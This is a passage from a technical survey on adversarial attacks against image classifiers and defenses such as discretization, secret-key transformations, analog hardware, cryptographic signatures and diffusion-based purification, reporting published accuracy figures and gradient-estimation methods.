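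Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, used this to check how much PGD misses. They adversarially trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The attack replaced each neuron's zero gradient with a surrogate gradient, and the versions differ in the surrogate used. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

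| Training and surrogate | No attack | PGD | Exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard tanh (slope 1 near the threshold, 0 elsewhere) | 35.42 | 22.79 | 11.13 |
| Tanh (smooth slope) | 38.79 | 24.98 | 14.70 |
| Tanh with tuned sharpness | 35.17 | 24.69 | 20.08 |
| The same, also trained on the solver's examples | 35.00 | 26.41 | 22.55 |

In the first row, more than two thirds of the images the network gets right have an adversarial example within the budget, but PGD found one for only about half of those images. The network resists every attack within the budget on 11% of the images, and another 12% seemed robust only because PGD failed on them. Choosing the surrogate to make the attack as strong as possible narrowed this gap, partly because that surrogate also improved training.

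The missing gradient does not explain the whole gap, because ordinary, differentiable networks show one too. Jia and Rinard report that, at the same budget, a small differentiable network kept 26.78% accuracy under PGD and 20.27% under exact analysis. The difference is 6.5 percentage points, of which at most 2.5 came from images on which the solver ran out of time. For the best-trained binarized networks, the gap was 5.7 points for the small version and 3.9 for the large one.

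Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, compared gradient attacks with integer programming, which searches for the image that most favors a chosen wrong class. They also built a faster method that works backwards one layer at a time, searching for signals in each layer that would produce the desired signals in the next. This method beat an iterated gradient attack on nearly every network they tried. They also plotted a small network's outputs as one input varied and found that its smooth approximation behaved very differently. But their gradient attack seems to have used that approximation in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, which Athalye and colleagues had found to be much weaker than BPDA.

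Exact methods quickly become too slow. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, Khalil and colleagues' solver took an average of 27 seconds on networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and 777 seconds with layers of 200. Jia and Rinard needed only 0.18 seconds per image for their large CIFAR-10 network because they had trained it to be easy to analyze. Without the training penalty that keeps the neurons' thresholds low, their solver averaged 206 seconds over 40 images and reached its one-hour limit on at least one. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every such network. These results therefore can't settle how robust quilting or JPEG is on ImageNet.

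A bug in a solver's code can also make its answer wrong. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) notes that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly given wrong results, and develops a solver whose proofs a separate program can check.

### When pixel discretization can help

Discretizing a picture replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few allowed values, so an attacker's change has no effect if every pixel still gets the same replacement. Chen, Wu and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, 2018) conclude that this can give real protection if the pixels form tight, well-separated clusters. They prove this for an idealized case in which every pixel is a slightly noisy copy of one of a few very different colors.

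MNIST comes close to this ideal, because nearly every pixel is almost black or almost white. Suppose the allowed values are 0 and 1 and the budget is 0.1. A pixel at 0.9 can fall no lower than 0.8 and always becomes 1, but a pixel at 0.55 can become either. For a given image, Chen and colleagues list the values each pixel could take after an attack:

$$C(x_i) = \left\{c : |x_i - c| < |x_i - c^{*}| + 2\varepsilon\right\}$$

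where *c*\* is the nearest allowed value. If the classifier is right for every combination of these values, no adversarial example exists within the budget, whatever method an attacker uses. Twenty undecided pixels give about a million combinations to check, so the researchers gave up on images with too many. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 test images in each category.

| Budget | Proved robust | Too many combinations | Some combination misclassified |
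| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 96.43 | 1.30 | 2.27 |
| 0.15 | 69.01 | 29.18 | 1.81 |
| 0.20 | 24.96 | 74.38 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 4.31 | 95.67 | 0.02 |

The first row describes a non-differentiable defense with proven robustness, so it refutes any general claim that such defenses only hide adversarial examples. The low figure in the last row mostly reflects the limits of the calculation. An adversarially trained network with the same kind of discretization kept 97.24% accuracy under BPDA at that budget, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between 4% and 97%. The certified network also seems to have been adversarially trained, and the certificate doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the discretization.

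Color photographs are much less suitable for discretization. To keep accuracy high on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues had to allow hundreds of colors, which lie close together. Under their formula, an attacker could produce about 2⁴⁷ different discretized pictures from a typical MNIST image with two values, and about 300²⁷⁶ from a typical CIFAR-10 image with 300 colors. (Their text gives 47 for MNIST, but that is the exponent.) With so many possible pictures, a fragile classifier will probably get at least one wrong. The count makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the count doesn't show how the classifier labels those pictures. Chen and colleagues note that the same argument applies to thermometer encoding.

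At a budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.5% accuracy under attack without color discretization and 46.9% with 300 colors. Using very few colors had a larger effect on a normally trained network. With two colors and retraining, its accuracy under BPDA at a budget of 2/255 rose from 4.2% to 46.7%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.0% to 68.5%. The 46.7% was measured only against BPDA, so a stronger attack might lower it.

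### Discretization with random noise

Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, combined discretization with noise. Their defense picks a few representative colors from the picture itself, adds random noise to every pixel, and replaces each noisy pixel with the nearest of those colors. Let *m* be the probability of the correct label minus the probability of the most likely wrong one, and let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the defense's outputs for the original image and for the attacked image, a measure of how easily one could tell them apart. They prove that a majority vote over enough random draws will almost certainly be right if

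$$D < \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

Since *m* can't exceed 1, *D* has to be below 0.5. With noise alone, the bound on *D* for an MNIST image at a budget of 0.1 is about 174, which is too high to be useful. Discretization lowers the bound because a pixel close to a representative color nearly always gets that color, with or without the attack. With a version that shrinks the image first, the guaranteed accuracy on MNIST was consistently higher than the undefended network's measured accuracy under attack.

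On ImageNet, the guarantee is useful only if the budget is below a tenth of one brightness level, a change too small for an ordinary image file to record. The evidence for the defense there therefore comes from attacks. With a budget of 4/255, the defense kept 29.4% accuracy, compared with 11.4% for noise alone and 2.3% with no defense. Zhang and Liang averaged 100 gradients per step but took only ten steps. They also built the images on a smooth version of the defense, without running the real one in the forward pass, so the 29.4% may be well above the true robustness.

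Without noise, accuracy under attack fell to a very low level. In a separate test on 100 ImageNet images, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also found a modest benefit from adding randomness to bit-depth reduction. High-confidence adversarial examples needed an ℓ₂ distortion above 0.025 or 0.035 against the randomized version, depending on the setting, and less than 0.02 against the deterministic one.

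The missing gradient seems to have contributed little to the defense's robustness. Zhang and Liang's smooth version replaces each noisy pixel with a weighted average of the representative colors, so an attacker can differentiate it directly. It kept 28.3% accuracy at 4/255, almost the same as the non-differentiable version, and was slightly more accurate at the two smaller budgets.

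## Secret keys, hidden hardware and hard computations

BPDA replaces a defense's gradient, but the attacker still has to run the real defense on every trial image. Some designers try to prevent that by keeping a number secret, as cryptographers do, or by building part of the network into hardware whose weights nobody can read directly. Other researchers have asked whether a defense could make adversarial examples provably hard to find, even for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier.

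### Secret designs and secret keys

Kerckhoffs's principle lets designers depend on a secret key but not on a secret design. If a company relies on a secret design, every device loses its protection as soon as somebody takes one apart, and the company then needs a new design, whereas a key can be replaced with another key.

A defense may keep a small secret even in a white-box test if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract it. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, take this standard from the evaluation guide by Carlini and colleagues. A missing gradient doesn't qualify as a key under this standard. Attackers already know that rounding, for example, has a slope of zero, and a designer can't replace that slope with a secret one.

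### Shuffling pixels with a key

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) puts a secret block in front of the classifier. The block rearranges the pixels of every picture in an order set by a secret key, and the classifier trains on the rearranged pictures. The attacker knows the architecture and the training data and can see the label the classifier gives any picture, but can't see the block's output.

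This defense is differentiable. Each output pixel equals one input pixel, so anyone with the key could run PGD with exact derivatives. An attacker without the key doesn't know which gradient entry belongs to which pixel. Taran and colleagues call non-differentiability desirable but not necessary, and accept that BPDA would work if the attacker could see the block's output.

Shuffling a whole picture destroys the local patterns that image classifiers rely on. In tests by AprilPyone and Kiya, a classifier with this defense got only 65% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, and 10% on ImageNet. They instead cut the picture into small blocks and treat every block in the same way. A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 color values, and the key determines one of three operations:

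- shuffling the 48 values;
- inverting half of them, so that *v* becomes 255 − *v*;
- encrypting half of them with a table that turns each value from 0 to 255 into a number from 0 to 999.

There are about 10⁶¹ ways to order 48 values. A block of 2 by 2 pixels allows only 479 million orders, so a determined attacker could try them all on a stolen copy of the classifier.

The encrypted version classified 92.30% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with no attack and 91.48% under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Under the threat model, the attacker had the classifier's weights and the algorithm but had to guess the key and could not see any output computed with the correct one, so even the query attacks ran with a guessed key. That restriction was essential. Against shuffling in 4-by-4 blocks, the gradient-free attacks SPSA and NATTACK had succeeded on 3.0% and 0.2% of images. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020),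 in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, then let the attacker see scores from the real system, and the same two attacks succeeded on 99.7% and 99.9%. They did equally well against Taran and colleagues' permutation.

Their remedy was to combine nine models with different keys. One model returns its scores to users, while a majority vote of all nine decides the label. SPSA's success rate fell to 8.9%, and NATTACK's to 1.7%. But both attacks relied on the scores of a single model, which has only one of the nine votes. An attack that needs only labels could use the voted label instead, and would then target the combined system, whether or not it succeeded.

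### LINAC

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, designed a keyed transformation that is much harder to imitate. For each picture, their defense, called LINAC, trains a small network Φ to reproduce it. The network receives a pixel's coordinates *p* and has to return the pixel's color *x*(*p*), so training reduces

$$\sum_{p} \left\| \Phi(p) - x(p) \right\|_2^2$$

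Training stops after ten passes over the picture. LINAC then replaces each pixel's colors with a list of numbers, the activations from the second of the network's five hidden layers, and gives these lists to the classifier.

The key is a 64-bit seed for a random number generator, which determines the network's starting weights and the order in which training visits the pixels. A picture always gets the same encoding unless the key changes. The attacker knows everything except the key, including the classifier's weights. The classifier gets 93% of CIFAR-10 images right with the correct key and about 30% with a random one. Rusu and colleagues tried 100,000 keys out of roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and the best gave 57%.

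BPDA needs the exact encoding for its forward pass, but the attacker can't compute that encoding, even for the training images. The attacker also can't train a network to imitate the defense, because there are no examples of the defense's output to learn from.

### Learning a way around the key

Rusu and colleagues therefore invented an attack that never runs the defense. In a parametric bypass approximation (PBA), the attacker takes the defended classifier *f*, freezes its weights, and trains a new front end *h* so that the two together classify ordinary pictures correctly:

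$$\psi^{*} = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[ L\left(f(h_{\psi}(x)), y\right) \right]$$

Here ψ stands for the weights of *h*. The attacker then runs PGD on *f*(*h*(*x*)) and submits the resulting images to the real system. The attack exploits the classifier's weights, which contain information about what the key does because the classifier was trained on keyed images.

PBA reduced the accuracy of AprilPyone and Kiya's block shuffling defense to 0% under both norms. Earlier attacks under the same threat model had left accuracy at 69% for the ℓ₂ norm. Shuffling is probably easy to bypass because it is linear and the same in every block, so a trained layer can reproduce it.

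LINAC did better. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10, counting an image as correct only if four types of attack all failed on it. In all but the last two rows, the attacker built the images on the kind of network named in the row, then used them against LINAC.

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ₂ budget of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 81.91 | 86.06 |
| Ten LINAC networks with the attacker's own keys | 75.64 | 83.48 |
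| BPDA on ten networks using a simplified LINAC | 51.17 | 71.89 |
| One adversarially trained network | 39.20 | 71.92 |
| All transfer attacks together | 37.04 | 68.41 |
| PBA | 35.32 | 61.23 |

The bypass classified 95% of unaltered test images correctly, slightly more than LINAC, but PGD fooled it on every image. Many of the altered images did not fool LINAC. Rusu and colleagues plotted the regions that each classifier assigns to each label, and the bypass had much smoother borders than LINAC, which may explain why those images failed to fool LINAC.

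These results don't make LINAC a strong defense. Attackers needed only an unrelated, adversarially trained network to bring LINAC's accuracy below 40% at the 8/255 budget, while the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard keep over 70% without any secrets. The attackers in these tests also never saw the real system's outputs, and access to outputs is what broke block shuffling. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders attacks, not that it is robust. There seems to be no later published attack on it, but that may only mean that few people have tried.

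AprilPyone, who also publishes as MaungMaung, has since accepted that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier keyed defense. In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) therefore hide the weights of the network's first layer and final classifying layer as well as the key, so PBA no longer has a complete classifier to freeze. On ImageNet, the defended network got 72% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 80% for the same network without a defense. Its accuracy was 64.7% under an attack built on the public pretrained network and 70.7% under one built on a copy retrained with a guessed key.

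The attacker who knew about the defense did less damage than the one who ignored it, which suggests that the informed attack was weak. Against a randomized version of the defense, the success rate of an attack that averaged over guessed keys rose from 8.5% with one key to 14.8% with five. MaungMaung and colleagues say the defense needs more testing against adaptive attacks.

### An optical layer with unknown weights

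A key stored in software can leak if somebody breaks into the computer. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, put the secret into a physical object. Their optical processor shines light through a material that scatters it, and a camera records the brightness that comes out:

$$m = |Ux|^2$$

The input *x* consists of zeros and ones, and *U* is a large matrix of random complex numbers. The material's structure determines *U*, and even the defender doesn't know its entries. The processor sits between the convolutional layers of an image classifier and its final layers. Since the defender can't backpropagate through the processor either, the earlier layers learn from a random projection of the final error.

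Cappelli and colleagues attacked this network with BPDA, replacing the step that turns signals into zeros and ones with a smooth curve, and *U* with a different random matrix. The attack did poorly, leaving the defended network 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an undefended one across the budgets they tried. However, this is weak evidence against BPDA in general, because BPDA requires a stand-in that resembles the real function, and two independently drawn random matrices share only their statistics.

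Attacks that need no gradient were less successful than usual but still often worked. With up to 15,000 queries per image, the best one succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images against the undefended network and 70% against a simulated version of the defense.

An attacker with access to the processor can also work out *U* by feeding in chosen inputs and measuring the brightness. Cappelli and colleagues report that for a matrix with 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to reach an error of 32%, and 19 hours to reach 8%. The processor in their white-box tests had only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. If the time grows with size as they say, recovering that matrix would take about 12 seconds at 32% error and just over 3 minutes at 8%.

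The defender can respond by changing the wavelength of the light, which changes *U*, and then retraining the final layers. A follow-up, *ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021), attaches an optical layer of the same size to adversarially trained networks and reports that training the new part takes as little as ten minutes. At this size, an attacker could therefore recover the matrix faster than the defender could adapt to a new one.

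*ROPUST* also tests how much a recovered matrix helps an attacker. In a simulation where the attacker used a blend of the real matrix and a random one, even a rough approximation was enough to break the defense. But existing recovery methods find a matrix that reproduces the processor's outputs, and its entries may differ from the real ones. Using such a matrix for the gradient reduced accuracy only partly, and the networks stayed more robust than without the optical layer.

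This may understate the danger. The gradient of |*Ux*|² depends on the same products of entries that determine the output. A matrix that matched the output for every input would therefore give the right gradient, even if its entries differed from those of *U*, as long as the attacker used it throughout the calculation. The attack in *ROPUST* seems to have substituted the recovered matrix at only one point.

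### Analog memory chips

Some chips obscure a network's weights as a side effect of how they work. An analog in-memory chip saves energy by storing the weights as electrical conductances and multiplying by passing currents through them. Programming the chip introduces small errors in the stored values, which also fluctuate each time the chip reads them.

Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024), in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, tested such a chip on CIFAR-10. It classified 84.3% of unaltered images correctly, about four percentage points less than the same network running in ordinary software. In their first experiments, the attacker designed adversarial images using a mathematical model of the chip. The real chip resisted these attacks better than any of the digital systems resisted attacks designed directly on them.

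They then gave the attacker the chip itself. In this hardware-in-the-loop attack, the attacker records the inputs *x* and outputs *ỹ* of each layer and estimates the weights that best explain them:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b} \left\| G x_b - \tilde{y}_b \right\|_2$$

The real chip performs the forward pass. For the backward pass, the attacker uses the estimated weights, with the straight-through estimator wherever a step has no derivative. This is BPDA with a physical device as the defense. The attack worked better than designing the images on a model of the chip, but less well than attacks on a digital version of the network.

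*On the Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks* (2021) describes an earlier study of similar hardware with a less favorable result for the defender. The hardware gave substantial protection against attackers who didn't know about it, but significantly less against attackers who had access to it.

Some of the chip's remaining advantage may come from how Lammie and colleagues measure success, since they count only images that the system classified correctly before the attack. As Gao and colleagues showed for random defenses, noise can make a system look more robust by causing it to misclassify vulnerable images before the attack, so that they aren't counted. Lammie and colleagues also found that more noise meant lower accuracy and higher robustness, and they expect the robustness to shrink as engineers make the chips more precise. One lasting benefit is that each chip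 has its own errors, so an attacker can't rely on images designed on one chip to work on another.

### A proof that rests on hard computations

Keys and hidden weights protect a classifier only while they stay hidden. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) prove that a classifier with no secrets can be robust against an attacker with limited computing power. Adversarial examples still exist, but no efficient algorithm can find them.

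Their construction starts with any classifier *h* that has adversarial examples, and adds a digital signature to each input. A signature scheme has two keys. The signing key produces a short signature σ for a message, and the verification key, vk, lets anyone check it. Whoever produces the picture *x* draws a fresh pair of keys, signs the picture, and attaches the signature and the verification key. The verification key is written in an error-correcting code, [vk], which a reader can decode correctly even after many of its bits have changed. The new classifier is

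$$h'(x, \sigma, [\mathrm{vk}]) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } x \text{ under vk} \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker wins by producing a wrong label, and a rejection counts as a failed attack. The budget limits how many bits the attacker may flip. Suppose the code can correct 1,000 flipped bits, the signature is 300 bits long, and flipping 5 bits of the picture fools *h*. With a budget of 1,000, the attacker can easily change those 5 bits, but then needs a valid signature for the new picture. Replacing the verification key with one whose signing key the attacker knows would take more than 1,000 flips, so the attacker must forge a signature under the original key. An attacker with unlimited time could find one by trying all possible signatures, changing at most 305 bits in total, but an efficient attacker can't.

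The proof turns any efficient attack on *h′* into an efficient way to forge signatures, so it depends on the signatures being secure. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. The short signatures in this construction require the stronger assumption that inverting the function takes exponential time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions of either kind exist.

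Garg and colleagues also give a version that has only two labels and never rejects an input. An attacker with unlimited computing power can make it wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing, but an efficient attacker almost never succeeds.

The construction detects tampering after an image is signed, but it doesn't improve image recognition itself. It would suit a camera that signs its files, but it wouldn't help with a sticker on a road sign, because the camera would sign the picture of the sticker. It would also reject a harmless change such as resaving the picture as a JPEG. Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for practical tasks such as image classification. Seven years later, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) still describes robustness for modern large-scale systems as far from being achieved, with the theory for proving it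 even further behind.

JPEG compression and quantization have no comparable proof because nobody has shown that breaking them would require solving a problem that cryptographers consider hard. An efficient attack on the signed classifier would also break a signature scheme, whereas several efficient attacks already work against JPEG defenses without breaking anything else. A zero derivative obstructs only attacks that rely on that derivative, so it doesn't prove hardness, which would require ruling out every efficient attack.

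The NP-completeness result for binarized networks doesn't fill this gap, because it shows only that some networks and inputs are hard to analyze, assuming P ≠ NP. A defense needs the search to be hard for nearly every picture it receives. Garg and colleagues prove that this stronger requirement can't be avoided. If efficient attackers do worse than unlimited ones against a classifier whose inputs can be generated efficiently, then one can also generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution, but one that no efficient algorithm can find. Showing that JPEG protects a classifier in this sense would therefore also show that compressed photographs are a source of such puzzles.

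*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, 2019) gives a guarantee for a randomized group of classifiers whose individual outputs stay hidden, but only against adversarial examples transferred from other networks.

### When secrecy rules out BPDA

BPDA falls outside a threat model if the attacker can't get the real defense's output for a trial picture. LINAC's threat model meets that condition, so breaking LINAC with the secret seed wouldn't refute its designers' claims. PBA works within the same threat model, so its results count. Ruling out BPDA therefore doesn't rule out every attack that uses the classifier's gradient. The defender also has to hide weights to stop PBA, and restrict or disguise the scores to stop query attacks. A company can do all this on its own servers, whether or not its classifier is differentiable.

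If the attacker owns the device, secrecy only delays BPDA. A phone or a car has to store the defense's key, and an optical processor or analog chip has to produce outputs for its owner's inputs. Once the attacker has extracted the key or can observe the keyed output, the usual attack works. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) found that a group of four keyed models kept high accuracy after one key leaked, whereas a model with a single key loses much of its accuracy when that key leaks.

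The delay can still be useful if breaking one device doesn't break the rest. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, propose giving every device its own key and adapting a pretrained network to each one, which takes far less computation than training each network from scratch. *Sitatapatra* (2019), which proposes another keyed defense, describes individual keys as impractical for products that sell for a few dollars. It suggests dividing the products into several dozen families that each share a key, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards do, so that an attacker would have to repeat the work for each family. Replacing a leaked key means replacing the classifier trained with it, so the defender has to deliver a new network to every affected device before the attacker extracts the next key.

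## Gradients through diffusion-based purification

Unlike keyed defenses, which are designed to stop attackers from running them, diffusion-based purification hides only its random noise from a white-box attacker, and every step is differentiable. But computing the exact gradient takes so much memory that researchers long relied on substitutes. In one comparison, the measured robust accuracy of the same defense ranged from 81% to 47% depending on the substitute used. Both sides accept that an attacker may use an approximate gradient here, but they disagree about which gradient is accurate enough to support a claim of robustness.

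### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove random noise from pictures. Image generators start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a new picture appears. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defense called DiffPure. It adds noise to the input up to a chosen step *t*\*, lets the diffusion model remove the noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The noisy picture is

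$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as *t*\* grows. The model then works backwards in small steps. In the common version called DDPM, each step is

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, α_t is the factor of ᾱ for a single step, and *z* is fresh noise scaled by σ_t. The noise added at the start must be large enough to remove the adversarial perturbation but small enough to preserve the image's content.

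On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses about a tenth of the full diffusion schedule, which makes ᾱ about 0.90 with the usual 1,000 steps. Diffusion models normally scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so the noise, relative to the image, has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0-to-255 scale. This is more than five times the common perturbation budget of 8.

This comparison makes the noise look more protective than it is. The noise is independent across pixels, but an attacker can coordinate the changes to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A full-budget perturbation, measured along its own direction, is 8 × √3,072 / 43, or about ten standard deviations of the noise. It is still detectable in the noisy image, so the defense depends on the diffusion model removing it.

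### Four ways to get a gradient

Once the noise is fixed, the purifier is an ordinary differentiable function. But backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer, and DiffPure repeatedly runs a network with tens of layers. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) puts the total at thousands of layers, with memory use growing in proportion to the number of steps. In its experiments with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, an earlier implementation that stored every intermediate result couldn't reach 30 steps on the graphics card used.

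The cheapest way out is BPDA with the identity function, which most designers of purifiers treated as the strongest available white-box attack.

Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation. In the simpler case without randomness, if the picture changes at the rate d*x*/d*t* = *h*(*x*, *t*), the gradient *a* of the loss with respect to the picture follows a second equation:

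$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} a$$

A numerical solver runs both equations backward from the purified picture, reconstructing the intermediate pictures instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant. The gradient is exact in theory, but the solver takes finite steps and its errors add up. Suppose the picture is a single number that starts at 1 and follows d*x*/d*t* = −*x*. Ten simple steps of 0.1 multiply it by 0.9 each time and end at 0.349. Ten steps back multiply it by 1.1 each time and end at 0.904 instead of 1. With a real network, such errors would lead the attacker to compute derivatives at pictures the purifier never produced.

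Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, proposed a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. This shortened purifier fits in memory, so the attacker can backpropagate through it directly. The resulting gradient is still an approximation, but the surrogate contains the same diffusion model as the defense.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient. The attacker runs the whole purifier and stores only the picture after each step. Going backwards, the attacker reruns one step from its stored picture, differentiates it, discards the intermediate results and moves on to the neighbouring step:

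$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t+1}} = \left(\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial x_{t+1}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}$$

A hundred stored CIFAR-10 images take only 307,200 numbers. The method is slower because every step runs twice. Kang and colleagues, who were the first to attack diffusion purifiers this way, handled 1,000 steps with almost constant memory.

### Why the identity fails

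A purified picture usually looks much like the original, which is the condition under which the identity is supposed to work. A small example shows why it can still fail. Suppose natural pictures always have two equal pixels, and a purifier replaces both with their average. It leaves every natural picture unchanged, so the identity looks like a perfect stand-in.

If a picture has two pixels, (0.60, 0.60), and the gradient of the classifier's loss is (3, −2), the straight-through attacker raises the first pixel by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. The purifier replaces both with their average, which is still 0.60, so it removes the attack completely. The true gradient, which includes the averaging, is (0.5, 0.5). An attacker who follows it raises both pixels to 0.65, the purifier leaves them unchanged, and the loss rises by 0.05.

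The identity function resembles this purifier on natural images but not in the directions the attacker wants to move. A diffusion model works similarly but is far more complicated. It has learned to keep changes that lead to other plausible images and remove the rest, so an attacker who ignores this will use much of the perturbation budget on changes that the model removes. A better stand-in needs to predict which changes the model will keep.

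### What the gradients found

Lee and Kim compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that also steers the denoising towards the input image, and ADP is an older method related to DiffPure. DISCO and SODEF are defenses without a diffusion model. The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly.

| Defense | BPDA | Adjoint method | Direct backpropagation |
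| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 74.38 | 46.84 (surrogate process) |
| GDMP | 75.59 | not reported | 24.06 (surrogate process) |
| ADP | 66.91 | not reported | 33.48 |
| DISCO | 47.18 | not reported | 0.00 |
| SODEF | not reported | 57.76 | 49.28 (exact) |

Against DiffPure, the supposedly exact adjoint gradient did worse than an acknowledged approximation by more than 27 points. SODEF allows a cleaner test of the adjoint method because it is small enough to compute the exact gradient with ordinary backpropagation. The classifier keeps 53.69% accuracy without SODEF. Under the adjoint method, adding SODEF appears to raise that accuracy by four points, but the exact gradient shows that SODEF lowers it by four points.

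Lee and Kim recommend using the exact gradient where memory allows and the surrogate process otherwise. They also recommend replacing AutoAttack with PGD that averages gradients over random draws. With the surrogate process, DiffPure still had 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

Other groups reached almost the same figure for DiffPure. Kang and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 70.64%, measured with the adjoint method, to 46.88%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a modified diffusion purifier, reported 45.83% for DiffPure. It also supports the surrogate process's premise that a shortened purifier has much the same weaknesses as the full one. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 denoising steps and 41.02% with ten.

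The attack by Kang and colleagues contains something besides checkpointing. They expected the gradient to vanish over so many layers, so they added a second loss that pushes each picture in the denoising phase away from the matching picture in the noising phase:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[w(t)\,d(x_t, x'_t)\right]$$

Here *x*ₜ and *x*′ₜ are the two pictures at step *t*, *d* is the distance between them, and *w*(*t*) weights the steps. This loss acts at intermediate steps, so its gradient passes through fewer steps. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the loss is needed.

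Kang and colleagues also tried two gradient-free attacks on DiffPure. Its accuracy fell only from about 89% without an attack to 83.37% under SPSA and 82.81% under Square Attack. Gradient-free methods had exposed the weaknesses of k-winners-take-all and PixelDefend, but an evaluator who relied on them here would have missed most of DiffPure's weakness. This is probably because the purifier's randomness changes the score more than the attacker's trial perturbations do, so the attacker needs many more runs to tell how a perturbation affects the score.

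### Errors in supposedly exact gradients

Checkpointing should have settled which gradient to use, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined the existing code for attacks on diffusion purifiers and reported problems in every implementation.

A rounding error can make the diffusion model run at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. A widely used software library converts the purifier's time steps to a different number format, and the error occurs if the checkpointing code doesn't do the same. Attackers have also averaged over too few random draws, because standard attack software purifies the draws one after another. Kassis and colleagues run them in parallel, which allows up to 128 draws per step on CIFAR-10. For purifiers whose steering depends on the noise, the backward pass also has to reuse exactly the noise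 from the forward pass.

The most serious omission involves steering, which researchers call guidance. A guided purifier compares the picture with the input at every step and adjusts the picture, so the input influences the result through each comparison. Basic checkpointing follows only the path through the pictures and misses the paths through the comparisons. The adjustment is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which machine learning software doesn't compute by default.

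MimicDiffusion is an extreme case because it generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. An attack that ignores the guidance therefore has no gradient path to the input. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing paths and measured 2.73%.

The two figures come from different scoring rules. Kassis and colleagues purified each attacked image 128 times and counted the attack as successful if the classifier was wrong even once. An image with only a 2% chance of being misclassified on each draw would be misclassified at least once in 128 draws 92% of the time. Kassis and colleagues also report 25.78% when they score each image by the majority of its 128 labels. A majority is harder to overturn than a single draw, so this figure is better evidence that the original 92.67% came from a broken gradient.

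The first test on DiffPure kept the old rule of purifying the finished image once. With only ten attack steps, accuracy was 48.05%, down from the 62.11% an earlier group had reported. This corrects the earlier figure but is no lower than the 46% to 47% that other groups had already found. Under the single-purification rule, there is no sign that better gradients would reduce DiffPure's accuracy much further.

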